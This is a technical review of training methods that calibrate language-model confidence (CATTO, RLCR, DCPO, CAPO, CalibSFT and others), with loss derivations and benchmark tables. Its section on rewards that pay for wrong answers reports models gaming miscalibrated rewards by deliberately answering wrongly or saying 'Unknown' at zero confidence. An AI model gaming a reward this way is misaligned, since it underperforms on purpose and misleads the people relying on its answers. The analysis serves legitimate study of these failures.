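DPO hardly constrains the absolute probability of an answer, so Parikh and colleagues add a term that does, and call the result CATTO. The term starts from the absolute error $|c - Z|$ at each token, where $c$ is the probability of the model's top token and $Z$ is 1 if that token is right and 0 if not. They justify this choice by showing that the average of this error is an upper bound on ECE.

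$Z$ has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth substitute, a sigmoid of the gap between the right token's probability $p^*$ and that of its strongest rival, $\bar p$:

$$\tilde z = \sigma(p^* - \bar p)$$

The calibration loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is then

$$L_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\tilde z_t(1 - c_t) + (1 - \tilde z_t)\,c_t\bigr]$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\bigl(L_{\text{cal}}(w) + L_{\text{cal}}(l)\bigr)$, where $w$ is the preferred answer, $l$ is the rejected answer and $\lambda$ is 0.1. For the rejected answer, $1 - \tilde z$ replaces $\tilde z$.

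### Where the loss is lowest

The gap between two probabilities ranges from −1 to 1, so the substitute ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. Even when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the token has only a 73% chance of being right by this measure.

For a fixed $\tilde z$, the loss pushes confidence to an extreme rather than towards the substitute. It equals $\tilde z + (1 - 2\tilde z)\,c$, which is a straight line in $c$, so it is lowest at full confidence when the right token is ahead and at the smallest possible confidence when a wrong token is ahead. For example, if the right token has a probability of 0.6 and its strongest rival has 0.3, $\tilde z$ is 0.574. The loss is then 0.489 at a confidence of 0.574 and falls to 0.426 at a confidence of 1.

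Parikh and colleagues concede in their appendix that absolute error on right-or-wrong outcomes drives confidence to 0 or 1. They present the substitute $\tilde z$ as the solution because $|c - \tilde z|$ is lowest at $c = \tilde z$. It is, but they train on a different loss. They state that this loss has its only minimum at $\tilde z$, which contradicts the constant slope $1 - 2\tilde z$ they derive for it elsewhere in the appendix.

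The appendix is also inconsistent about whether gradients pass through the substitute. One proof holds it fixed, while another lets it change with the model's weights. The choice doesn't change the direction of training if the top token has more than half the probability. If the top token has less than half, the extra gradient can make the right token less likely, because a smaller $\tilde z$ then lowers the loss.

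The upper bound on ECE also fails when the substitute replaces the real outcome. A model that is certain of its top token and always wrong has an ECE of 1, but its calibration loss is 0.73.

### What counts as the right token

In a preferred answer, the correct token is the one that comes next. The answers contain a chain of reasoning followed by a short label, so most of the term measures how well the model predicts the wording of the reasoning.

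For a rejected answer, the formula again treats the next token of the text as correct, then reverses the target, so the loss becomes 1 minus its ordinary value. The calibration term therefore lowers the model's confidence where it correctly predicts the rejected text and raises it where it predicts a different token, even if the token in the text is a harmless word in the reasoning. If the chosen and rejected answers are the same length and start with the same words, the calibration terms for those words cancel out.

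The term therefore works much like a second preference loss. It could still help calibration, because a rejected answer ends with a wrong label, and a model will often predict that label with near certainty given the reasoning before it. But its effect on any single token is tiny. If an answer has 300 tokens, β is 0.1, and the model gives the final label a probability of 0.9 and one rival 0.1, then at the start of training DPO's gradient on the label's logit is about 0.005 and the calibration term's is about 0.00001.

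### What the experiments found

Parikh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on answers sampled from DeepSeek-R1. They treated correct answers as preferred and wrong ones as rejected, so the training pairs reflect correctness more than ordinary human preferences. They tested the model on RewardBench 2 (picking the best of four chatbot responses), SNLI and ANLI (whether one sentence follows from another), TLDR (which of two summaries people preferred) and CommonsenseQA. They measured confidence as the probability of the label after the model wrote its reasoning.

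The table compares CATTO with SFT, plain DPO, and two other calibration methods added to DPO. One is RCFT, the supervised repair by Xiao and colleagues. The other adds a log loss between the model's confidence and the same substitute for correctness. The first five numeric columns give ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | SFT | DPO | DPO, then RCFT | DPO + log loss | CATTO | Accuracy, DPO → CATTO (%) |
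|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 65.4 → 64.1 |
| SNLI | 25.2 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 75.4 → 78.5 |
| ANLI | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 72.0 → 72.5 |
| TLDR | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 63.9 → 64.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 73.4 → 73.1 |

CATTO's ECE was 2.2 to 7.6 points lower than DPO's. It beat the better of the other two methods by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, and on every dataset except SNLI this margin was smaller than the typical variation between runs. On ANLI, SFT with label smoothing had a lower ECE than any of these methods, at 15.8%.

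The CATTO models were still badly calibrated, with ECEs of 15% to 26%. This is partly a problem with the measure, since Yaldiz and colleagues found that the label's probability is usually close to 1 once the model has written its reasoning.

Parikh and colleagues also trained the models on MMLU and tested them on the same five datasets. CATTO's ECE was 1.5 to 10.4 points lower than DPO's, but the models were so inaccurate that this is hard to interpret. The CATTO model correctly answered 29.6% of the two-option TLDR questions and 16.8% of the four-option RewardBench 2 questions, both worse than random guessing. On every dataset except RewardBench 2, SFT with label smoothing had an ECE within 0.8 points of CATTO's.

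Parikh and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered in-domain ECE by at most 1.6 points, much less than in other studies. Their baseline differed from the usual one because they used the fitted temperature to sample new answers instead of only rescaling the confidence in existing ones.

### Why did calibration improve?

CATTO models received much less preference training than plain DPO models. Parikh and colleagues trained the CATTO models for two passes over 500 pairs, after finding that CATTO worked best with limited training. They gave plain DPO six passes and don't mention a 500-pair limit. They also don't report the obvious control, which is CATTO's training schedule with λ set to zero.

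Less training probably doesn't fully explain CATTO's lower ECE. DPO hardly raised ECE above the SFT level on any dataset, while CATTO ended 2 to 7 points below that level. Stopping DPO early would explain this only if a little DPO improves calibration and more DPO undoes the improvement. Higher accuracy accounts for some of the gain on SNLI, where accuracy rose by 3.2 points and ECE fell by 7.6.

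Unlike CATTO's loss, the log-loss version is lowest when confidence equals the substitute, so it discourages confidence above 0.73, even in correct answers. Yet the two methods' ECEs differed by only 0.5 to 1.7 points. The features they shared, including the limit of 500 pairs, may therefore have mattered more than the exact calibration term.

RCFT took 1,410 to 2,909 minutes to train on one GPU, 18 to 39 times as long as DPO. DPO took 70 to 78 minutes and CATTO took 76 to 135. The runs made different numbers of passes, so these totals don't isolate each loss's effect on training time. CATTO took three to five times as long per pass as DPO.

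### Choosing the most confident answer

Parikh and colleagues also tested whether the confidences help choose between answers. Their procedure, Confidence@k, samples $k$ answers to a question and keeps the one whose label has the highest probability. No other rule for choosing among the samples would do better if each confidence equaled the answer's chance of being right, but in practice the confidences only need to rank the samples well.

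The CATTO models were 1 to 9 points more accurate with eight samples than with a single answer on all five datasets. On ANLI, for example, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.5%. Plain DPO models gained nothing on RewardBench 2 and lost 1 to 7 points on the other datasets, so their most confident answers were often wrong.

This is better evidence for CATTO than the small differences in ECE, because it shows that the confidences were useful for a practical task. But it has the same problem of unequal training, and Parikh and colleagues didn't compare the rule with choosing the most common answer.

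### Correcting the reward

In RLHF, the reward model can reward overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 7 to 10 (out of 10) to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad.

They then trained Llama3-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They say ordinary PPO harms the calibration of stated confidence, but in their figures for this model, ECE was lower after PPO than before it in 9 of 12 comparisons. The training prompts in that experiment didn't ask for a confidence. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, the model learned to state a confidence of 10 out of 10 almost every time. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy was 77.5% and its ECE was 22.2%, which imply an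 average confidence of about 99.7%. So the reward model's bias does cause overconfidence if training rewards responses that state a confidence.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs labels for whether answers are right. PPO-M retrains the reward model on preferred responses $w$ and rejected responses $l$, each with a high and a low confidence added:

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(w,\text{high}) - R(w,\text{low})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R(l,\text{low}) - R(l,\text{high})\bigr)$$

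The reward model learns to favour high confidence in good responses and low confidence in bad ones, rather than confidence that matches the chance of being right. If 60% of the responses it can't distinguish are preferred ones, PPO can magnify that majority into near-constant high confidence, just as preference training magnifies small majorities among answers.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the response, scores what is left as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores:

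$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

This reward is also linear in confidence, so stating full confidence maximizes the expected reward whenever the model's expected score is even slightly above the average, $\Delta$. Stating zero confidence guarantees a reward of $\Delta$, however bad the response is. For example, if the average is 2, a response that scores 1 gets a reward of 0 with full confidence and 2 with zero confidence.

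Both corrections still helped. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence, in percent, when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Dataset | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
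| Counting objects | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61 for both methods, so the stated confidences were not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model was right 10% of the time, but its average confidence was still about 91%. Scores on two chat benchmarks stayed within a point of ordinary PPO's.

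Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss. This worked better on Mistral-7B, at least when the model reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 41.8% to 18.9% and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. They also trained the same model with ordinary DPO on the same data, the kind of control missing from the CATTO experiments. That alone lowered ECE to 34.6% and raised AUROC to 0.60, so the extra training accounted for about a third of the fall in ECE. On SciQ, the control model was better calibrated than the one trained with the new loss.

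### Correcting the confidence in each claim

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a single confidence score can't show which are doubtful. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train models to write a list of separate claims, each with its own confidence score. The final answer includes only claims that score at least 0.8.

Training starts with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning that keeps the claims relevant and checkable. DPO then calibrates the confidences. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and an automated fact-checker compares the claims with evidence from a web search. The answer with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected one. To make the preferred answer, a larger model rewrites the confidences and the reasoning behind them but leaves the claims unchanged. For example, if an answer gave a false date a confidence of 0.9, the preferred version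 would give the same date a confidence near 0.

Because the two answers contain the same claims, DPO can't lower its loss by favouring better facts. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards true claims and excludes the confidence tokens from the update so that it doesn't train them directly. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to cause hallucinations, and on biographies.

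| After this stage | FactBench accuracy (%) | FactBench ECE (%) | FactBench Brier | FactBench AUROC | Biography ECE (%) | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and checkability | 78.1 | 15.7 | 0.200 | 0.605 | 43.8 | 0.618 |
| DPO on confidences | 82.5 | 15.9 | 0.214 | 0.648 | 19.5 | 0.688 |
| Rewards for true claims | 84.4 | 13.6 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 18.9 | 0.676 |

DPO made the confidences better at separating true claims from false ones. On biographies it also more than halved ECE, though the original model's token probabilities had an even lower ECE, 12.4%. On FactBench, ECE hardly changed and the Brier score got worse, ending at 0.195. Giving every claim a confidence of 84.4%, the model's accuracy, would have scored better, at 0.132.

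Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC because ECE and the Brier score can reward a model for always stating its average accuracy. This criticism applies more to ECE than to the Brier score, and the poor scores show that the confidence levels were still wrong. The training pairs may be partly responsible, because their rewritten confidences are above 0.8 for supported claims and near 0 for unsupported ones. The model learns from these pairs which claims to trust more, but not how often claims of a given kind are true.

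Accuracy rose during the DPO stage, by 4.4 points on FactBench and 15.5 on biographies, which is surprising because the paired answers contained the same claims. Liu and Wang suggest that better calibration also helps the model generate true claims. A simpler possibility is that the reported accuracy covers only the claims that pass the 0.8 threshold, so better confidence estimates would raise it by filtering out more false claims.

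The full method also worked on Qwen3-4B, raising its FactBench accuracy from 53.2% to 80.4% and its AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661. For Llama, Liu and Wang also tried replacing the DPO stage with reinforcement learning on a Brier reward. This gave a lower AUROC than DPO (0.602 compared with 0.648), but better ECE and Brier scores. They attribute the lower AUROC to sampled answers making different claims, so that differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are true rather than how well the confidences match the claims' correctness.

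## Can reinforcement learning reward both right answers and accurate confidence?

Reinforcement learning can reward both, at least on questions like those used in training. The best-tested reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. In most published comparisons, it cuts ECE by at least half, and it usually lowers accuracy by no more than two percentage points. But some similar-looking rewards train a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

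### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual right-or-wrong reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses how unsure it is, and writes a confidence $q$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

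$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its average reward by stating $q = p$. That average is then $p^2$, which is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance, so the model also gets more reward for finding answers that are more likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model can't raise its average reward by giving one.

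Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails here because it has no upper limit. If it replaces the squared error, an answer with honest confidence $p$ receives an average reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 0. A model that is only half sure therefore gets a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper score works if the reward for being right is large enough.

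### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on Big-Math, a collection of maths problems, and on a version of HotpotQA in which they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some questions were much harder than others. The classifier in the table is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

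| Method | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate, so it must have reported near-certainty for almost every answer. It is a weak baseline because nothing in its training taught it to state a confidence. The classifier is a stronger baseline. RLCR outperformed it on HotpotQA, but on maths the two had the same ECE and the classifier was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's advantage there is that it needs one model instead of two.

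RLCR's confidences carried some information beyond the average, but not much. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 it would have scored by stating 62.1% confidence on every question.

The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

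### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The failure of log loss is an example of confidence reward hacking, a term used by Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They consider any pair of functions where $f(c)$ is the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ is the reward for a wrong one, and work out which pairs a model can't exploit.

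The reward must meet two conditions. Reporting the true probability of being right, $p$, must maximize the expected reward for every $p$, as with any proper score, and a right answer at the lowest confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets the second condition because both answers earn 0 as confidence approaches 0. If the weight on the squared error is doubled, a right answer with a confidence near 0 earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. An answer with honest confidence then earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is less than the wrong answer's 0 whenever $p$ is below 0.5. With log loss at full weight, this threshold is about 0.65.

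Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with their own modified HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy in percent by difficulty.

| Reward | When a deliberate mistake pays | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | Never | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | Below 50% | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
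| Correctness minus log loss | Below about 65% | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Minus squared error, nothing for correctness | Always, unless certain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up when it is unlikely to answer correctly. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

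A model doesn't always game a reward that it could game. The doubled penalty lowered accuracy almost not at all on Big-Math, but drove it to zero on DeepMath-103K, another set of maths problems. Tan and colleagues made log loss safe by cutting its weight to about 0.19. In theory, the model then gains from a deliberate mistake only when its answer has less than about a 0.5% chance of being right, and limiting the allowed confidences removes even that incentive.

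A reward can pass the test and still train a model poorly. A model trained with one of the paper's rewards that can't be gamed, a hybrid of squared error and log loss, scored 33% on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues argue that adding any calibration term to the reward creates a conflict. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more common raises average confidence. But calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its average confidence. They prove that in this case the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

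The proof depends mostly on the assumption that accuracy stays fixed while confidence changes. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and have a confidence of 0.95, while the rest are wrong and have a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.91, which is 0.31 above accuracy. If training raises the share of right answers to 70%, average confidence rises to 0.92 and the gap shrinks to 0.22. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones always raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence, so it can't widen the gap. The RLCR derivation also shows that accuracy and calibration don't conflict at the optimum.

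A more convincing reason to expect interference is that GRPO gives each response a single score and applies it to every token. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, seven with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.3. Under RLCR, the seven get a reward of almost 1 and the last gets 0.51. Because the last response scores below the group's average, training makes its correct reasoning less likely, even though only its confidence was inaccurate.

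Ma and colleagues address this problem with decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which scores the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness and the confidence tokens only on calibration. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of whether this answer was right (1 or 0) and the share of the group's answers that were right. With equal weights and six of eight answers right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

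The confidence reward is minus the absolute distance from this target, which brings back the problem with absolute error. If the model can't tell which of its eight answers are right, it earns the most reward by stating 87.5% confidence in each, although only 75% are right. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate confidence, but their proof requires a strictly proper score, and their reward isn't one. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism.

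DCPO still did well in the DCPO paper's tests, which used Qwen3-8B trained on maths problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, DCPO's accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so most of the advantage was in accuracy. Recombining the two rewards, with DCPO otherwise unchanged, lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. That is good evidence that separation helped this particular reward.

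The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is weaker than it looks. Plain GRPO scored 60.4% when Ma and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, as RLCR models do. RLCR scored less than a point below the second figure. It beat GRPO on three of the five benchmarks and lost on the two years of AIME, which have only 30 problems each. Its accuracy there was 32.8% against GRPO's 40.0% in 2024, and 24.1% against 28.3% in 2025.

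### Changing the answer token directly

Some software measures a model's confidence by the probability of its answer token instead of a written percentage. This probability is nearly always close to 1 after a chain of reasoning, so Yaldiz and colleagues train it with a separate loss. They use GRPO for every token except the answer token, where they use cross-entropy. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if it is right, and equal probabilities for all the options if it is wrong.

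They chose equal probabilities so that a penalty wouldn't push the chosen option below the others, which would make the answer contradict the reasoning. But this leaves some overconfidence. If there are $K$ options and the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average target for the chosen option is $p + (1-p)/K$, which is above $p$ whenever $p < 1$. With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 85%.

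| Model and task | ECE, GRPO → new loss (%) | Accuracy, GRPO → new loss (%) | ECE, SFT (%) | Accuracy, SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | 24.4 → 16.0 | 73.7 → 73.7 | 7.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 17.0 → 12.9 | 81.8 → 79.2 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 14.8 → 10.6 | 83.8 → 82.4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, moderation | 12.2 → 8.7 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 3.5 | 83.7 |
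| Qwen3-4B, moderation | 11.0 → 7.1 | 89.0 → 89.6 | 5.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, moderation | 10.7 → 7.1 | 88.8 → 88.5 | 3.9 | 88.1 |

The new loss removed about a quarter to a third of GRPO's calibration error. On the two-option moderation task, the target alone would leave a gap of five or six points between confidence and accuracy, so the target probably accounts for much of the remaining ECE.

Yaldiz and colleagues describe the accuracy differences as marginal, which is fair for moderation but less so for CommonsenseQA. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points of accuracy there and ended level with SFT, which had a lower ECE and needed no reasoning.

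### Rewarding the right order

Some purposes require only that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train models to produce this ordering. They measure confidence as the average log probability of a response's tokens.

They show that GRPO already works on pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question. It tries to widen the difference in confidence between them, but pushes equally hard on every pair. It can therefore keep improving on pairs that are already in the right order while others stay reversed. Their method, calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), replaces this with a logistic loss:

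$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the right response's confidence minus the wrong one's, and $\tau$ is a constant. The strength of the training signal from each pair is now proportional to $1/(1+e^{t/\tau})$. With $\tau = 0.5$, this factor is 0.73 when the wrong response's confidence is higher by 0.5 and 0.27 when the right one's is higher by 0.5, so training concentrates on reversed pairs.

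CAPO also ignores right responses that the original model gave a very low probability, on the theory that they are lucky guesses. It ignores wrong responses that the original model gave a very high probability, because they may contain only a small error. This kept training stable, but it also exempts some of the model's most confident mistakes from correction, which seems odd for a calibration method.

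On AIME 2025, the chance that a right response had higher confidence than a wrong one to the same question was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was about the same as GRPO's or better. When Wang and colleagues used the confidences to choose among sampled answers to two years of AIME problems, the larger model's accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO.

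These comparisons are within a single question, so they don't show whether the model is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. CAPO also doesn't give users a confidence percentage, and Wang and colleagues don't report ECE.

### Asking about the reasoning as well

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning ($c_r$) and one in its answer ($c_a$). It adds a penalty to the RLCR reward. When the answer is right, the penalty is a multiple of $(c_a - c_r)^2$, to encourage the two confidences to agree. When the answer is wrong, it is a multiple of $c_r^2$, to discourage confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

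Together, the penalties make the expected reward highest when the model states a confidence slightly below the true probability. If both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the best strategy is to state 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. This push towards caution may still be useful in models that are usually overconfident.

| Model | Accuracy, RLCR → RL-ARC (%) | ECE, RLCR → RL-ARC |
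|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8 → 56.5 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 → 66.1 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 52.1 → 56.7 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

These are averages over six maths benchmarks. Lee and Lee also tried each penalty separately on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions outside maths. The penalty on wrong answers reduced ECE from 0.20 to 0.15. The agreement penalty raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but ECE was 0.21.

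Surprisingly, the penalty on wrong answers works by itself. Without the agreement penalty, a model could avoid the wrong-answer penalty by always stating a reasoning confidence of 0, and the answer confidence that earns the most reward would be the same as under RLCR. The wrong-answer penalty probably works because the model writes both numbers in much the same way, so training that lowers one also lowers the other.

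### Confidences that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that a model sometimes produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

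They prove that the training signal for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model writes that value. If a model writes "20%" in one response in a thousand, training will be very slow to make it write "20%" more often, even when that is the right figure. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

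Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 were right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Wang and colleagues then pick equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from every response but reasoning only from the correct ones.

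This training spreads the stated confidences over several values. ConfTuner's loss was designed to prevent that spread, but here the spread is useful because it gives reinforcement learning different confidences to select from.

They tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B. Besides RLCR and DCPO, these were ReDoubt, which trains only the confidence of a finished RLVR model, and CoCA and C3RL, which train answers and confidence together. The table gives averages over eight maths benchmarks, without and with CalibSFT.

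| Method | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.5 → 8.6 | 82.4 → 86.3 | 65.3 → 67.2 |
| DCPO | 12.2 → 10.4 | 78.2 → 85.1 | 64.7 → 64.8 |
| ReDoubt | 16.9 → 14.3 | 81.1 → 87.0 | 65.6 → 67.6 |
| CoCA | 20.0 → 18.5 | 80.7 → 85.6 | 63.6 → 65.1 |
| C3RL | 28.1 → 14.4 | 68.4 → 79.7 | 65.6 → 66.2 |

The most striking result is DCPO's drop in ECE on MinervaMath, from 29.1% to 8.8%. This isn't typical, since its average ECE fell by less than two points. The gains in AUROC are more consistent and probably matter more, because they mean the model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

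CalibSFT isn't a substitute for reinforcement learning. Used alone, it cut ECE on maths from 34.4% to 14.2%. On general questions outside its training data, it cut ECE from 46.9% to 25.5% and made the model less confident overall. But the model's confidence also became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 65.7% to 61.2%.

### Which scoring rule works best?

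Forecasting is a cleaner test of the scoring rule because the model only has to state the probability of an event. It can't improve its score by preventing the event, so the reward needs no separate term for correctness and can safely use log loss.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, showing it only articles from before a cutoff date. They compared five proper scoring rules as rewards, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same. The table shows results on 965 held-out questions.

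| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector $(p, 1-p)$. The beta scores let the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(8,8) improved calibration least, which is unsurprising because it puts almost all its weight on forecasts near 50%. It gives an error at 10% less than a thousandth of the weight of an error at 50%, but only 28.5% of the events happened, so most good forecasts were well below 50%.

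The differences among the other four are small, and most come from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds and found that small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. These results give no strong reason to prefer the log score or the Brier score over the other.

The training algorithm may matter as much as the score, because it can turn a proper score into one that is no longer proper. Turtel and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model's sampled forecasts are evenly split between 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.9 does better than 0.6 by 0.15 if the event happens and worse by 0.45 if it doesn't, so 0.6 is better on average. Standard GRPO rescales both differences to the same size, so 0.9 does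 better 60% of the time and worse by the same amount 40% of the time, and training favours the overconfident forecast.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Taken together, the results of several of these papers suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration in RLCR is usually small, although the same papers present it as an established problem.

| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR (%) | ECE, RLVR → RLCR (%) |
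|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 37 → 3 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 maths sets | 72.9 → 72.7 | 26 → 10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 6 maths sets | 56.9 → 54.8 | 40 → 22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 6 maths sets | 66.6 → 66.0 | 32 → 16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled | 6 maths sets | 59.5 → 52.1 | 35 → 29 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5 maths sets | 57.4 → 56.5 | 37 → 14 |
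| Wang and colleagues (CalibSFT) | Qwen3-8B | 8 maths sets | 64.2 → 65.3 | 32 → 14 |

The direction of the effect differs among the three studies of Qwen3-8B. They used different training software, prompts and benchmarks, which could easily account for differences of about a point. The CalibSFT comparison also gives little support to the idea that separating the rewards protects accuracy, since DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR.

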